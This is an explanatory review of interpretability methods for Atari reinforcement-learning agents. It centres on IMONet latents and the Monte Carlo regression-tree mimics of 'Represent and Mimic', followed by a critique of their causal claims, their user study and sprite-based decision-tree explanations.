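If h is 1.0 and g is 0.2, u is about 0.85 and v about 0.57. We can calculate h and g from u and v, so a decoder can draw exactly the same frame from either pair. u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve as h and g, so the penalty is the same. Training therefore does not favor the bird's height and the gap's height over these two mixtures.

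*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) uses a rotation of this kind as its example and proves that the problem affects every model whose prior is the same for all frames. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that any set of independent latents has infinitely many equivalents in which every new latent depends on all of the old ones. The study also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the study found no way to pick out the good models without the true labels.

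The solution is to use extra information about each frame. Khemakhem and colleagues let the prior over the latents depend on another observed variable, and require the latents to be independent given that variable. IMONet uses the action and the reward as the observed variable.

For example, suppose the bird's height varies less in frames where the agent flaps, with variance 0.25, while the gap's height still has variance 1. Within those frames, h and g are still independent, but u and v now have a correlation of −0.6. A prior that requires independence within those frames therefore favours h and g over the mixtures. The variance has to change for this to work, because if flapping changed only the average height, u and v would remain independent within those frames.

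However, the proof requires nk + 1 different values of the extra information for n latents whose distributions each have k adjustable parameters. IMONet's bell curves have two parameters, so the 16 latents of one slot alone would require 33 values. Flappy Bird has two actions and three possible rewards, which makes at most 6 combinations. Space Invaders has 12, with six actions and a reward of 0 or 1, and Assault has 14. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that the latents are identifiable in these games, though they may still be, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

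Using the reward is also awkward because the reward comes after the action, so the encoder's description of a frame can depend on something the agent couldn't have known when it chose that action.

### Independent latents and hidden causes

Liu and colleagues argue that if disentanglement makes the latents independent, no hidden common cause connects any two of them, so the tree can capture causal relations between the latents and the agent's action values.

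Independent latents don't seem enough to show that the things in the game have no common causes. In recordings of a good Flappy Bird agent, the bird's height and the gap's height are not independent, because the agent steers the bird towards the gap. A model that requires independent latents has to describe such frames in other terms, such as the distance between the bird and the gap. That may be a good description, but the independence would come from the way the model describes the frames. IMONet's prior also requires independence only among frames with the same action and reward, which still allows correlations across the whole dataset.

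A safer way to study causes is to change a latent, decode the result and give the new frame to the agent. Liu and colleagues include a calculation like this in their analysis of the tree. It intervenes on the agent's input, but how the picture changes depends on what the latent represents.

### Do two training runs agree?

Liu and colleagues checked identifiability by training the same kind of network twice and comparing the latents. They paired each latent from one run with a latent from the other, choosing the pairs that made the overall correlation as high as possible. The average correlation across these pairs, called the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), is close to 1 if both runs found the same latents, even in a different order.

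Represent and Mimic compares an ordinary VAE, a VAE with the action and reward added, MONet, which uses slots, and IMONet, which has both the slots and the extra information. In all three games, the slots and the extra information improved the agreement, while the ordinary VAE showed no evidence of identifiability. The scores come from three runs and appear only as curves, so it's hard to say exactly how large the differences are. In a separate illustration, two ordinary VAEs with five latents each, trained on Flappy Bird, learned latents that varied different things.

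A high MCC here shows that IMONet learns consistent latents across runs, but they may not match the true values. Khemakhem and colleagues used the MCC to compare their latents with known true values in artificial data, and their method scored above 95%. Two runs of IMONet could agree perfectly even if both had learned the mixtures u and v instead of the true values. Some of the agreement might also come from the action and reward, which both encoders receive as inputs and some latents could pass on.

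In Flappy Bird, the latents could have been compared with the true positions, which the game software can provide. This would have shown whether any single latent follows the bird's height and nothing else.

### Masks and traversals in the three games

Liu and colleagues show sample pictures of the masks and rebuilt frames but don't measure the error. In Flappy Bird, the three masks roughly cover the background, the pillars (the pipes) and the bird. The slides for a survey of 12 people labelled the third mask "Bird and part of a pillar". For Space Invaders and Assault, the paper identifies one mask as the background and doesn't name the other two.

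Represent and Mimic uses latent traversals to show what each latent means. The method encodes 1,000 random frames and averages the results to get a typical set of 48 latents. It then moves one latent from its lowest to its highest value while keeping the other 47 fixed, and decodes a picture at each step. A person names whatever changes across the pictures.

The paper's two main examples are from Flappy Bird. The first latent of the bird's slot changes the vertical distance between the bird and a pillar, and the third latent of the pillars' slot changes the length of the left pillar. The bird slot's latent therefore resembles v, the mixture of two heights, more than it resembles h. This makes sense if the bird's slot also contains part of a pillar. Distance is arguably what a player cares about, but "the bird's slot" is then a misleading name, and changing this latent isn't the same as moving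 the bird.

A traversal also starts from a single point, the average of 1,000 frames, which may not look like any frame from the game. A latent that changes a pillar's length there could have a different effect when the pillars are in other places. Ruling this out would require repeating the traversal from many real frames.

In the survey, Liu and colleagues showed traversals to 12 reinforcement-learning practitioners from four universities and report that all 12 recognised what the latents meant. The participants chose from five options and could tick several. All 12 ticked the distance between bird and pillar, their relative position, and the pillar's shape, but 7 also ticked the bird's location and 6 the pillar's location. This is understandable, because the distance can't change unless something in the picture moves. The participants had also already seen the slides with the labelled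 masks, and choosing from a list is easier than naming what an unfamiliar row of pictures shows.

The survey covered only Flappy Bird, the simplest of the three games. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the latents are not guaranteed to have clear meanings in every game. If a latent has no clear meaning, a tree that splits on it may still predict the agent's action values, but nobody will be able to put the rule into words.

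### Bullets and rows of aliens

Space Invaders is a much harder test. Suppose a bullet covers 4 of the 16,384 pixels in a frame. Leaving it out hardly changes the rebuilt picture, and including it means encoding more information, which the training penalises. The training may well favour leaving it out, even though bullets kill the player. In *Slot Contrastive Networks*, Racah and Chandar (2020) criticise models that learn to rebuild still images for devoting much of their capacity to the background and missing small or faint objects. Liu and colleagues don't report whether any of their latents tracks a bullet. If none does, the tree can't explain why the agent dodges.

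Speed is also a problem. The three values per pixel are presumably red, green and blue, which would mean IMONet receives one frame at a time. A single frame doesn't show whether the bird is rising or falling, or which way a bullet is travelling. The action gives a hint, since a bird that has just flapped will go up, but it doesn't give the bird's speed.

The aliens raise a different problem because there are so many of them. IMONet uses one slot for the background, which leaves two for the cannon, the shields, the bullets and every alien. It can't give each alien its own slot, so its latents can at best describe the aliens as a group. They can't support an explanation like "The agent fired because the alien on the left was in range" unless a latent happens to track that one alien. By comparison, *Unsupervised Image Decomposition with Phase-Correlation Networks* (Villar-Corrales and Behnke,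 2021) allowed for 50 objects per frame in Space Invaders. Even systems built for many objects can miscount them. The tracker in *Exploiting Spatial Invariance for Scalable Unsupervised Object Tracking* (2019) was off by about three objects on average in this game.

A model can reconstruct a frame well without separating its objects into slots. When Villar-Corrales and Behnke tried Slot Attention, a popular successor to MONet, on Space Invaders, it rebuilt the frame almost perfectly but scattered the objects across its slots, and one slot held pieces of several objects.

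*Boosting Object Representation Learning via Motion and Object Continuity* (Delfosse, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) measured how well such methods find objects in eight Atari games, including Space Invaders. Slot Attention scored 4% on average and another method, SPACE, scored 38%, though on a different measure of detection. SPACE found the objects in Space Invaders, but its latents didn't separate the types well. The researchers then added two training signals, one from the motion between frames and one from the fact that objects rarely vanish from one frame to the next. Detection rose to 95% for Slot Attention and 85% for SPACE. The study didn't include MONet or IMONet, so these figures don't measure how well IMONet's slots work, but they suggest that single frames are a poor basis for learning objects in these games.

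They also ran a test that would suit IMONet. They trained agents on perfect lists of objects and then replaced the lists with learned ones. In Boxing, the average score fell from 36 to −3.5 with objects from SPACE, which is worse than random play (−0.5), and to 8.4 with the two extra training signals. If an agent can't play with the learned objects, the objects probably lack something it needs, but the agent may also fail because it isn't used to their errors.

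Newer methods address some of these weaknesses. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes DINOSAUR, which reconstructs the features of a pretrained image network instead of pixels, and Slot Contrast, which trains each slot to stay with the same object over time. Slot Contrast would help tell one alien from its identical neighbours. Neither method names the latents, so a person would still have to look at the pictures and decide what each number means.

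## Represent and Mimic: copying the agent with a small tree

The 48 latents describe the picture. In the second half of Represent and Mimic, Liu and colleagues connect them to the agent with a regression tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. One question might be whether the first latent of the bird's slot is below 0.12. The number estimates an action's advantage, which is how much more reward the agent expects from that action than from the state as a whole.

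### Fitting a tree to eight states

A program builds the tree from recorded play. It starts with all the states in one group and picks a question that divides them into two groups, so that the advantages within each group are similar. It then divides the new groups in the same way. The groups left at the end are the tree's leaves, and each leaf predicts the average advantage of its states.

In eight invented states from Flappy Bird, flapping has the advantages −3, −2, −2, −1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. The average is 0, so a tree with a single leaf predicts 0, and its average squared error is 36/8 = 4.5. One latent in this example is negative in the first four states and positive in the rest, perhaps because it tracks how far the bird is below the middle of the gap. Splitting on that latent gives two leaves that predict −2 and 2, and the error falls to 0.5.

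More splits would reduce the error further, but not by much. Cutting both leaves into pairs brings it down to 0.25. The best possible cuts, which separate the −3 and the 3 from their neighbours, bring it down to 0.17. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a leaf costs. At a price of 0.2 per leaf, the totals are:

- one leaf: 4.5 + 0.2 = 4.7
- two leaves: 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9
- three leaves: 0.33 + 0.6 = 0.93
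- four leaves: 0.17 + 0.8 = 0.97

The tree with two leaves wins narrowly. At a price of 0.1, the tree with four leaves would win.

The real trees learn from 40,000 recorded steps. Their inputs are the 48 latents, the action and the reward. Because the action is an input, a single tree covers all the actions and can split on whether the action is "down".

### What a leaf costs

Liu and colleagues derive their price from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data while keeping whatever helps to predict a chosen target. They want a tree that maximises

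I(Φ; Y) − λ I(Φ; X)

Here Φ is the tree, Y the advantages and X the inputs (frames, actions and rewards). I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term measures how much information the tree preserves about the advantages. The second measures how much it preserves about the inputs, and λ sets how heavily this is penalized.

Because these quantities are hard to compute, they maximise a lower bound instead. One part of the bound trains IMONet, and another rewards keeping a variety of candidate trees. The remaining part selects the tree by minimum description length, which means preferring the model that allows the shortest message. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the latents, but only the sender knows the advantages. The sender transmits a tree, followed by corrections for the states where the tree's prediction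 is off. A bigger tree makes the first part of the message longer and the second part shorter. The quantity to minimise is

L(y) + λ L(φ)

where L(y) is the cost of the corrections and L(φ) the cost of the tree φ. The cost of the corrections is

L(y) = log Σ (Nᵢ / N) σᵢ²

with Nᵢ the number of states in leaf i, N the total number of states, and σᵢ² the variance of the advantages within that leaf. The sum is the average squared error from the example above. The cost of the tree is approximately

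L(φ) = log[(2L − 1)² / (L^(3/2) (L − 1)^(1/2))] + (2L − 1) H(L / (2L − 1))

This is the length of a string describing the tree's shape, with a 1 for each split and a 0 for each leaf. The paper defines L as the number of splits, but a tree with 2L − 1 nodes has L leaves, so the formula makes more sense if L counts leaves. H is the number of bits per symbol, which is close to 1 because splits and leaves are almost equally common. A tree with 62 leaves takes about 125 bits, and each further leaf adds about 2.

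With λ at 0.05, the value used in the experiments, each further leaf therefore adds about 0.1 to the penalty. Because the error enters as a logarithm, the benefit of a leaf depends on the percentage by which it reduces the error. A new leaf is worth adding if it cuts the remaining squared error by about 7%. In the example with eight states, this rule would produce a tree with well over two leaves, because reducing the error from 0.5 to 0.17 removes two thirds of it.

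Liu and colleagues criticise earlier methods for limiting trees through hand-chosen settings, such as a maximum depth. However, λ is also chosen by hand, and it largely determines the tree's size. In a literal message about 40,000 states, cutting the squared error by just 0.01% would save more than the 2 bits that describe a new leaf's place in the tree. The trees stay small because the objective weighs the description length of the whole tree against the corrections for a single average state. The formula also leaves out the bits needed to state which latent a split uses and where its threshold lies. So λ is better understood as a control on tree size than as a value that information theory determines.

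### Looking ahead before choosing a split

Most programs for building trees are greedy. At each step they choose the split that gives the largest immediate reduction in error, and they never reconsider it. This fails when two features matter only in combination.

Suppose one alien remains in Space Invaders. Firing has an advantage of 1 if the cannon and the alien are on the same side of the screen, and −1 if they are on opposite sides. All four combinations of left and right are equally common. Splitting on the cannon's side alone or the alien's side alone leaves each group with an average advantage of 0 and the same error as before. A greedy program therefore ranks neither feature above a useless one, although splitting on both would remove the error completely.

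Liu and colleagues look ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, a method better known from programs that play board games. Their version, Monte Carlo Regression Tree Search (MCRTS), treats building the tree as a game in which each move adds a split. There are now two trees to keep apart. A node in the search tree is a whole way of dividing the data into groups, so every path through the search tree spells out one candidate regression tree. A round of search, or play, goes as follows:

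1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising splits until reaching a position that the search has not yet expanded.
2. Score the regression tree at that position as −L(y) − λ L(φ).
3. Add up to 10 possible next splits.
4. Update the average score and the number of visits for every split along the path.

"Most promising" in the first step means the highest value of

Q(J, f) + c √( log(m − 1) / (n(J, f) + 1) )

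where Q is the average score so far after choosing split f in position J, n is the number of visits to that split, m is the number of the current play, and c controls how much the search explores. In Flappy Bird, c is 0.1. After 100 plays, a split with one visit gets a bonus of about 0.15, and a split with 50 visits gets 0.03. A split that looked slightly worse at first therefore gets more chances, and in the Space Invaders example, the search can discover that splitting on the cannon's side pays off one move later.

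After 200 plays, the program keeps the split with the most visits and starts searching again from there. This is slower than greedy splitting, even with many searches running in parallel. Searching over raw pixels would have taken too much computation to attempt, so MCRTS needs the short list of latents. The paper sometimes calls the result the optimal tree, but 200 plays with 10 options at each position cover only a small part of the possible trees, so the search isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

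### Small trees with similar errors

Liu and colleagues compared their trees with several older methods. CART is the standard greedy method. VIPER, which Liu and colleagues adapted to predict advantages, trains a series of trees and concentrates on the states where the choice of action matters most. M5 grows a large tree and prunes it, leaving either a constant or a linear formula at each leaf. Linear model trees also put a formula at each leaf, and their two versions use different rules for choosing splits.

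The table gives the number of leaves for some of these methods, with the root mean square error (RMSE) in brackets. A lower error is better. A plus sign marks leaves that contain a linear formula.

| Inputs and method | Flappy Bird | Space Invaders | Assault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, CART | 1007 (0.169) | 705 (0.210) | 642 (0.259) |
| Pixels, M5 with constants | 1144 (0.105) | 1558 (0.218) | 1605 (0.306) |
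| Pixels, M5 with formulas | 612+ (0.085) | 1303+ (0.188) | 1351+ (0.228) |
| Pixels, linear model tree (Gaussian mixture) | 303+ (0.163) | 249+ (0.191) | 307+ (0.127) |
| IMONet latents, CART | 204 (0.137) | 375 (0.191) | 315 (0.203) |
| IMONet latents, VIPER | 191 (0.159) | 313 (0.179) | 319 (0.181) |
| Ordinary VAE latents, MCRTS | 61 (0.159) | 85 (0.189) | 85 (0.186) |
| IMONet latents, MCRTS | 62 (0.134) | 76 (0.164) | 83 (0.165) |

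The full method produces trees 8 to 16 times smaller than CART on pixels, with a lower RMSE in all three games. Both versions of M5 have lower errors than the full method in Flappy Bird, and a linear model tree does in Assault. But M5 with constants needs 1144 leaves in Flappy Bird. The other version of M5 and the linear model tree put a linear formula at each leaf, which makes them much larger than trees with the same number of constant leaves. A formula over pixels has 49,152 weights, so hundreds of them are too much for a person to read.

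The main measure in the paper is variance reduction, the amount by which a tree's splits reduce the variance of the advantages. For the full method it is 0.0853 in Flappy Bird, 0.0537 in Space Invaders and 0.0753 in Assault. Adding the remaining squared error to each figure gives a rough estimate of the total variance in the advantages, of which the trees account for about 83% in Flappy Bird, 67% in Space Invaders and 73% in Assault.

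However, the mean absolute error, which gives less weight to large errors, is lower for CART on pixels than for the full method in Space Invaders (0.109 against 0.114) and Assault (0.093 against 0.115). The paper also reports variance reduction per leaf, which favours small trees almost by definition. In the example with eight states, this measure is 2.0 for the tree with two leaves and about 1.1 for the more accurate tree with four.

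Comparing tree sizes is also not quite fair when only one method is penalized for adding leaves. CART could keep splitting as long as each leaf had at least 10 states, so nothing required it to stop at 62 leaves. Liu and colleagues ran a better test, using the IMONet latents and giving every method the same number of leaves, up to 30. MCRTS reduced variance the most, which is good evidence that looking ahead helps.

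The object slots make the latents only slightly more useful for predicting advantages. With MCRTS, latents from an ordinary VAE lead to trees of about the same size, with errors only 13% to 19% higher. The square roots of the reported variances over five runs give a typical spread for the full method of about 0.03 in Flappy Bird, 0.01 in Space Invaders and 0.07 in Assault. The reduction in error relative to the ordinary VAE is larger than this spread only in Space Invaders. The slots may still be worthwhile because they make the latents easier to interpret.

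### Errors that the test can't detect

Each recorded step contains the advantage of only the action the agent took. Only about 500 of the 50,000 recorded actions were random. In Flappy Bird, which has two actions, about half of those match the agent's preference, so roughly 250 steps contain an action the agent would have rejected.

Explaining a choice means comparing it with the alternatives. To explain why the agent didn't flap, we need the advantage of flapping in a state where the agent preferred not to. The tree can estimate this because the action is one of its inputs, but the estimate comes mostly from other states, where flapping was the right move. The tree could therefore be badly wrong about rejected actions and still have a low error on the test data.

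The reward causes a different problem. It arrives after the action, so a split on it can't explain why the agent acted. In Space Invaders and Assault, the target is presumably V(s′) + r − V(s), the version suggested for A3C. If so, a tree that takes the reward r as an input already has part of the target it is trained to predict. Liu and colleagues describe the trees trained on pixels as using only frames and actions, so access to the reward could account for some of the difference between the methods. They don't report how many splits use the reward.

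They also don't report letting the tree play, and it currently couldn't, because IMONet needs the reward for a step before it can encode the frame. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (2018), an earlier paper with the same first author, introduced this kind of mimic tree for agents and called play performance the most relevant measure. Letting the tree choose the moves would at least reveal mistakes that add up over time, since the tree would soon reach states that the agent avoids. That would be useful even though a tree meant to explain an agent arguably doesn't need to play well.

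How often a copy agrees with its agent may not reflect how well it plays. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) compares simple copies of agents in two other Atari games. In Ms. Pacman, one copy chose the same action as its agent 82.9% of the time but played poorly. In Road Runner, a decision tree agreed with its agent only 54.7% of the time but played better than the agent did. High agreement can also be meaningless if the agent always takes the same action. In *ReShap* (2026), a similar study, recordings of one type of agent contained only one distinct action in each of these games, so a copy that always pressed that button would have matched the agent perfectly.

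### Ten out of twelve preferred the tree

The same 12 practitioners who looked at the latent traversals also ranked three kinds of explanation for Flappy Bird: a saliency map, a tree that splits on pixels, and the tree that splits on latents. The interviews were separate, and nobody told the participants which method was new.

Ten of the 12 participants ranked the tree with latents first, and the other two preferred the saliency map because it was more straightforward. All 12 ranked the pixel tree last. Liu and colleagues also found that all 12 recognised what the latents captured, while 7 did so for the saliency map and 4 for the pixel tree.

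With 12 participants, the true share of people who would prefer the tree could be anywhere from about half to nearly everyone. A more serious problem is that the slide they based their ranking on described the pixel tree as large, with over 1000 nodes, and the latent tree as smaller, with less than 100. Participants could easily guess which answer the researchers hoped for. The figure of 100 is also too low, because a tree with 62 leaves has 61 splits and thus 123 nodes. The recognition question had no correct answer to compare the responses with, because nobody knows what a saliency map "captures".

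Most importantly, the participants only stated a preference. They didn't use the tree to predict the agent's next move or to find a fault in the agent. The study therefore measured how much researchers in the field liked the explanations, and they may have liked the tree mainly because it was short. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022) repeats that 83% of respondents preferred the tree, which can give the impression that the study had more than ten participants.

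In the human study in *ReShap*, participants used a decision tree and a set of input values to answer four questions. The researchers recorded their answers, how long they took and how much they trusted the tree. The inputs had names like "Feature 12" and values like 15111.683, so the questions tested whether participants could follow a tree from top to bottom, which most people can, rather than whether they understood anything about the game.

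### Reading one rule aloud

The paper's main example of a causal rule comes from Flappy Bird, where the action "down" means not flapping. Roughly, the rule is that not flapping has an advantage of 0.23 when the first latent of the bird's slot is at least 0.12 and the fourth is at least 0.71. An ordinary step earns 0.1, so this advantage is worth a little more than two steps of survival.

The first latent tracks the vertical distance between the bird and a pillar. Liu and colleagues don't give a meaning for the fourth in the text, even though the rule is meant to describe its effect. The thresholds are not in pixels either. To make a split readable, they average the latents of the states on each side and decode the two averages into pictures. For one split near the top of the tree, the bird is closer to the upper pillar on one side, where not flapping has a larger advantage. This is sensible,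 because flapping could send the bird into the pillar.

These pictures can be ambiguous because the two groups of states differ in more than the latent that the tree split on, and their averages show those other differences too. If birds near the upper pillar also tend to be near the left edge of the screen, both differences may appear in the pictures, and the viewer can't tell which one the split was based on.

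The paper compares the scores of five runs but not their trees, so we don't know whether another tree would contain the same rule. Two trees can predict equally well with different splits, especially if several latents carry similar information. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* reports that separately trained copies of cascading decision trees, a related design, had different structures, which made them harder to interpret. Consistent latents make such differences less likely but don't rule them out.

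### A split on the wrong feature

The rule predicts the advantage, and Liu and colleagues also call it causal. Part of that claim is uncontroversial, because the agent's network computes its output from its input. If we change the input and the output changes, the change in the input caused it. No outside factor can interfere, as one usually can in medicine and economics.

The problem is that the tree learns from recorded play rather than from changed inputs. Many features vary together in recorded play, and the tree uses whichever one predicts best.

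Suppose a Space Invaders agent reacts only to bullets. Moving left has an advantage of 1 if a bullet is coming down on the cannon and −1 if not, and both cases are equally common. Bullets usually come from aliens directly overhead, so "alien overhead" and "bullet overhead" agree in 90% of the recorded states. Splitting on the alien gives leaves that predict 0.8 and −0.8, which removes 64% of the variance. Splitting on the bullet would remove all of it if the latents described bullets correctly. But bullets are tiny, and if that makes the relevant latent right only 75% of the time, the split removes just 25%. The tree then splits on the alien and produces the rule that the agent moves left to get away from aliens.

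This rule would do well on recorded test data, since aliens and bullets go together there too. To expose it, someone has to separate them:

- Delete the bullet and keep the alien. The tree's prediction doesn't change, but the agent's advantage for moving left falls from 1 to −1.
- Delete the alien and keep the bullet. The tree's prediction falls from 0.8 to −0.8, but the agent's advantage stays at 1.

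This problem can still arise because IMONet's latents can be correlated across the recordings, even though they were supposed to be independent. The tree can also go wrong because a feature is missing or poorly encoded, as the example shows.

### The one intervention in the paper

Liu and colleagues did run something close to the right test, for one latent in Flappy Bird. They set the distance latent to 0 in all the recorded states, decoded the results into new frames, and gave these to the agent to get new advantages. They then removed the splits on that latent from the tree and recomputed its prediction. For the rule above, the prediction fell from 0.23 to 0.11, and they take the difference as the influence of the distance. They promise "causal impacts" in the abstract, but report no other such pair of numbers in the paper.

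This intervenes on the agent's input, so it's better evidence than the tree's splits alone. But the two numbers seem to describe different groups of states. The 0.23 is an average over states where the distance latent is at least 0.12. Removing the split on that latent puts states below 0.12 in the same leaf. For example, if 100 states with an average of 0.23 are joined by 100 with an average of −0.01, the new average is 0.11, even if the agent ignores the distance.

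A simple control would solve this by decoding the same states without changing the latent, giving those frames to the agent, and averaging over the same enlarged group. Comparing that average with the 0.11 would isolate the effect of the distance and cancel out any effect of the decoder, whose slightly inaccurate pictures might themselves change the agent's evaluations.

Even with this control, the decoder could change several things at once. The bird's slot also contains part of a pillar, so setting the slot's distance latent to 0 might move the bird, the pillar or both. Editing the game itself, as Atrey and colleagues did for Breakout and Amidar, would avoid this problem. A full test would edit every feature the tree splits on, in many states, and check whether the agent's advantages change by as much as the tree predicts. Liu and colleagues didn't run such a test, so although their intervention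 can fairly be called causal, the tree's rules can't yet.

### What online learning does and doesn't settle

*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024), a later work by two of the paper's four authors, argues that an agent learning from its own experience can treat correlations between its own actions and their outcomes as causal.

In their example, a hockey player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and scores only if the goalie is unwell. The player and the goalie are each healthy half the time. A coach who doesn't know about the player's health sees that shots from close range go in half the time. But if the coach orders the player to shoot from close range, the chance of scoring is only a quarter, because the player may be too unwell to score. The player's health influences both the decision to shoot and the result. A player who learns from experience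 knows their own health and takes it into account, so for them the two probabilities are equal.

The result concerns what happens in the game when the agent takes an action, whereas a mimic tree's splits concern how the agent's evaluations depend on features of the state. The result is therefore not a defence of mimic trees, though the title could be read as one. The tree's input is also limited to 48 latents, so if these leave out a bullet that the agent can see, the tree lacks one of the reasons for the agent's behaviour.

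Other parts of the paper weaken the case for interpreting the tree causally. Schulte and Poupart write that models with independent latents are "restrictive for causal modelling", partly because they don't allow one latent to cause another. In a game, a flap changes the bird's speed, which changes its height, so models with this restriction can't represent much of what a causal model would need to describe.

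Their discussion of imitation is the most relevant part. Suppose a program learns to drive by copying an expert, and its view includes the car's own brake light. The light is on almost exactly when the expert brakes, so the program learns to brake when the light is on. It matches the expert nearly perfectly in the recordings, but on the road it doesn't brake for other cars. If we forced the light on, the expert would be no more likely to brake than usual.

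Schulte and Poupart therefore suggest that a copy should match what the expert would do if placed in a given situation, rather than what the expert does in situations that arise on their own. They call this causal behavioural cloning and leave it for future research. For a mimic tree, it would mean training on the agent's responses to edited frames as well as recorded ones. This should be easier with a game-playing network than with a human driver, since one can show the network any frame and record its action. The hard part is producing frames in which only the intended feature has changed.

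### Newer work on the same problems

The method doesn't seem to have a direct successor from 2025 or 2026, but newer papers deal with some of its weaknesses.

One of these is the need to choose λ. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) also grows decision trees with Monte Carlo tree search, but it scores each tree separately for correctness and explainability. The search keeps a set of trees for which it has found no alternative that is better on both scores. A logic solver then checks whether any similar tree is better than the ones it kept. A user can then decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter tree. The paper is about machine-learning models in general, so nobody has shown that this works for the trees of a game-playing agent.

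The latents also have no names. In *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025), a model that handles both pictures and text proposes meaningful features, and reinforcement learning then trains a tree on them. This would avoid rules about unnamed quantities, such as the fourth latent of the bird's slot, but someone still has to check that the program for each feature measures it correctly.

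That tree also differs from a mimic tree in that it plays the game itself. In *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) study ways of training trees directly for reward, and note that most research on trees for such tasks still imitates neural networks. *SPOT* (2025) gives a reason for training directly: a small tree will struggle to copy a network's strategy that is too complex for it, but a simpler strategy may also earn a good reward.

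Training a tree directly for reward makes good sense for someone who only needs a readable program that plays well. The tree's rules are the actual reasons for its moves, and there is no separate agent for it to misrepresent. But it can't help anyone who already has a trained network and wants to know why that network moved left. The tree might dodge bullets while the network runs away from aliens, and studying the tree would not reveal the difference.

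## Decision trees and formulas over detected objects

The tree in Represent and Mimic splits on latents, which a person has to name by looking at pictures. If a program first detects the objects on the screen and lists their positions and speeds, a tree can split on quantities that already have names. Some researchers use these lists to train a tree that copies an existing agent, as Liu and colleagues did with latents. Others use them to train a formula or a set of rules that plays the game itself.

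### Finding sprites without training anything

Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, copied agents that use Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, in 13 Atari games. A short program finds the objects in each frame. It treats the most common colour as the background and groups the remaining pixels into connected patches of the same colour. Each patch counts as a sprite with a shape, a position and a speed, which is the change in position since the previous frame. The program sorts sprites that look the same, like the aliens in Space Invaders, by position.

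Sieusahai and Guzdial prove that this translation is one-to-one, so no two frames produce the same list. They argue that every pixel outside the background belongs to exactly one sprite, so putting the sprites back on the background recreates the frame. The proof doesn't cover an earlier step, in which the program halves the frame's height and width and loses some detail.

They present the proof as showing that the list is rich enough to train an accurate copy of the agent. But the original pixels are also a lossless description, and trees over pixels are very hard to read. The list helps explain the agent only if a small tree can use it to copy the agent well.

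A small decision tree often can't capture relations between objects accurately, because each of its tests uses only one number. Suppose a Flappy Bird agent flaps whenever the bird is below the lower edge of the gap, and both heights can be anything from 0 to 1. The tree can't compare the two heights directly, so it has to divide the edge's range into bands and test the bird's height separately in each. With eight bands, it needs 16 leaves and still gets about 3% of cases wrong. These errors occur when the bird is almost level with the edge, where a wrong move is most likely to cause a crash.

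### Thirteen games and two failures

For each game, Sieusahai and Guzdial recorded the agent in 25 episodes that began with 0 to 24 idle steps. They trained a decision tree to predict the agent's action from the sprites, then tested it on five new episodes with 25 to 29 idle steps. They repeated the experiment with sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the previous action. The table shows how often the tree and the agent chose the same action, in percent. The last column is from a separate test described below.

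| Game | Held-out parts of the 25 episodes | New episodes | New episodes, sticky actions | Agent changed its action after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kung Fu Master | 98.7 | 99.9 | 85.5 | 73.6 |
| Space Invaders | 78.9 | 99.5 | 65.3 | 70.0 |
| Q*bert | 97.5 | 99.1 | 97.2 | 74.1 |
| Seaquest | 93.2 | 99.0 | 72.6 | 76.8 |
| Breakout | 92.3 | 98.2 | 96.3 | 92.5 |
| Gopher | 93.5 | 98.1 | 83.4 | 46.8 |
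| Ms. Pacman | 98.0 | 97.4 | 98.5 | 94.6 |
| Atlantis | 89.5 | 96.2 | 90.0 | 54.8 |
| Asterix | 95.7 | 95.7 | 66.9 | 40.6 |
| Star Gunner | 87.5 | 95.0 | 82.4 | 69.2 |
| Pong | 90.3 | 90.0 | 83.6 | 92.8 |
| Demon Attack | 87.7 | 67.8 | 64.6 | 62.7 |
| Boxing | 74.1 | 58.0 | 76.2 | 86.0 |

The method did worst in Demon Attack and Boxing, which Sieusahai and Guzdial had included because their sprites break its assumptions. Sprites in Demon Attack have several colours, so the program cuts them into pieces. In Boxing, the moving arms keep changing the boxers' shapes, each of which the program treats as a different sprite. Sieusahai and Guzdial also blame the lack of features that relate one object to another, the same problem as with the bird and the gap.

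Strangely, the Space Invaders tree agreed with the agent 99.5% of the time on new episodes, but only 78.9% of the time on held-out parts of the 25 episodes. Sieusahai and Guzdial take the higher figure as evidence that the trees learned a general model of the agent. But the new episodes may have largely repeated old ones, since Atari games are deterministic without sticky actions. With sticky actions, agreement on new episodes was only 65.3%.

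They don't report how often each agent chose its most common action, so we can't tell how much of the agreement always guessing that action would achieve. They also don't report the size of the trees, and they show only the top three levels of one tree. They used the default settings of a standard software package, which put no limit on size, so a full tree could have far more leaves than the 62 to 83 in Represent and Mimic, and a person might be able to read only a small part of it.

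### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A tree could predict the right action for the wrong reason, so Sieusahai and Guzdial tested whether the agents depended on the same sprites as the trees. They used an ensemble of 100 trees instead of a single tree, and picked the top 10% of sprites by Shapley value, which measures how much each input contributed to a prediction. They replaced those sprites' features with values from other states, choosing the swap that most reduced the ensemble's confidence in its original prediction. When given the altered states, the agents changed their actions 72% of the time on average across the games.

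This test improves on agreement rates because it changes the agent's input instead of only observing its play. But it has no control condition. An agent might also change its action if someone swapped the least important sprites, because the frame looks odd. The Boxing result makes this a serious concern, because the agent changed its action in 86% of cases although the single tree agreed with it only 58% of the time on new episodes.

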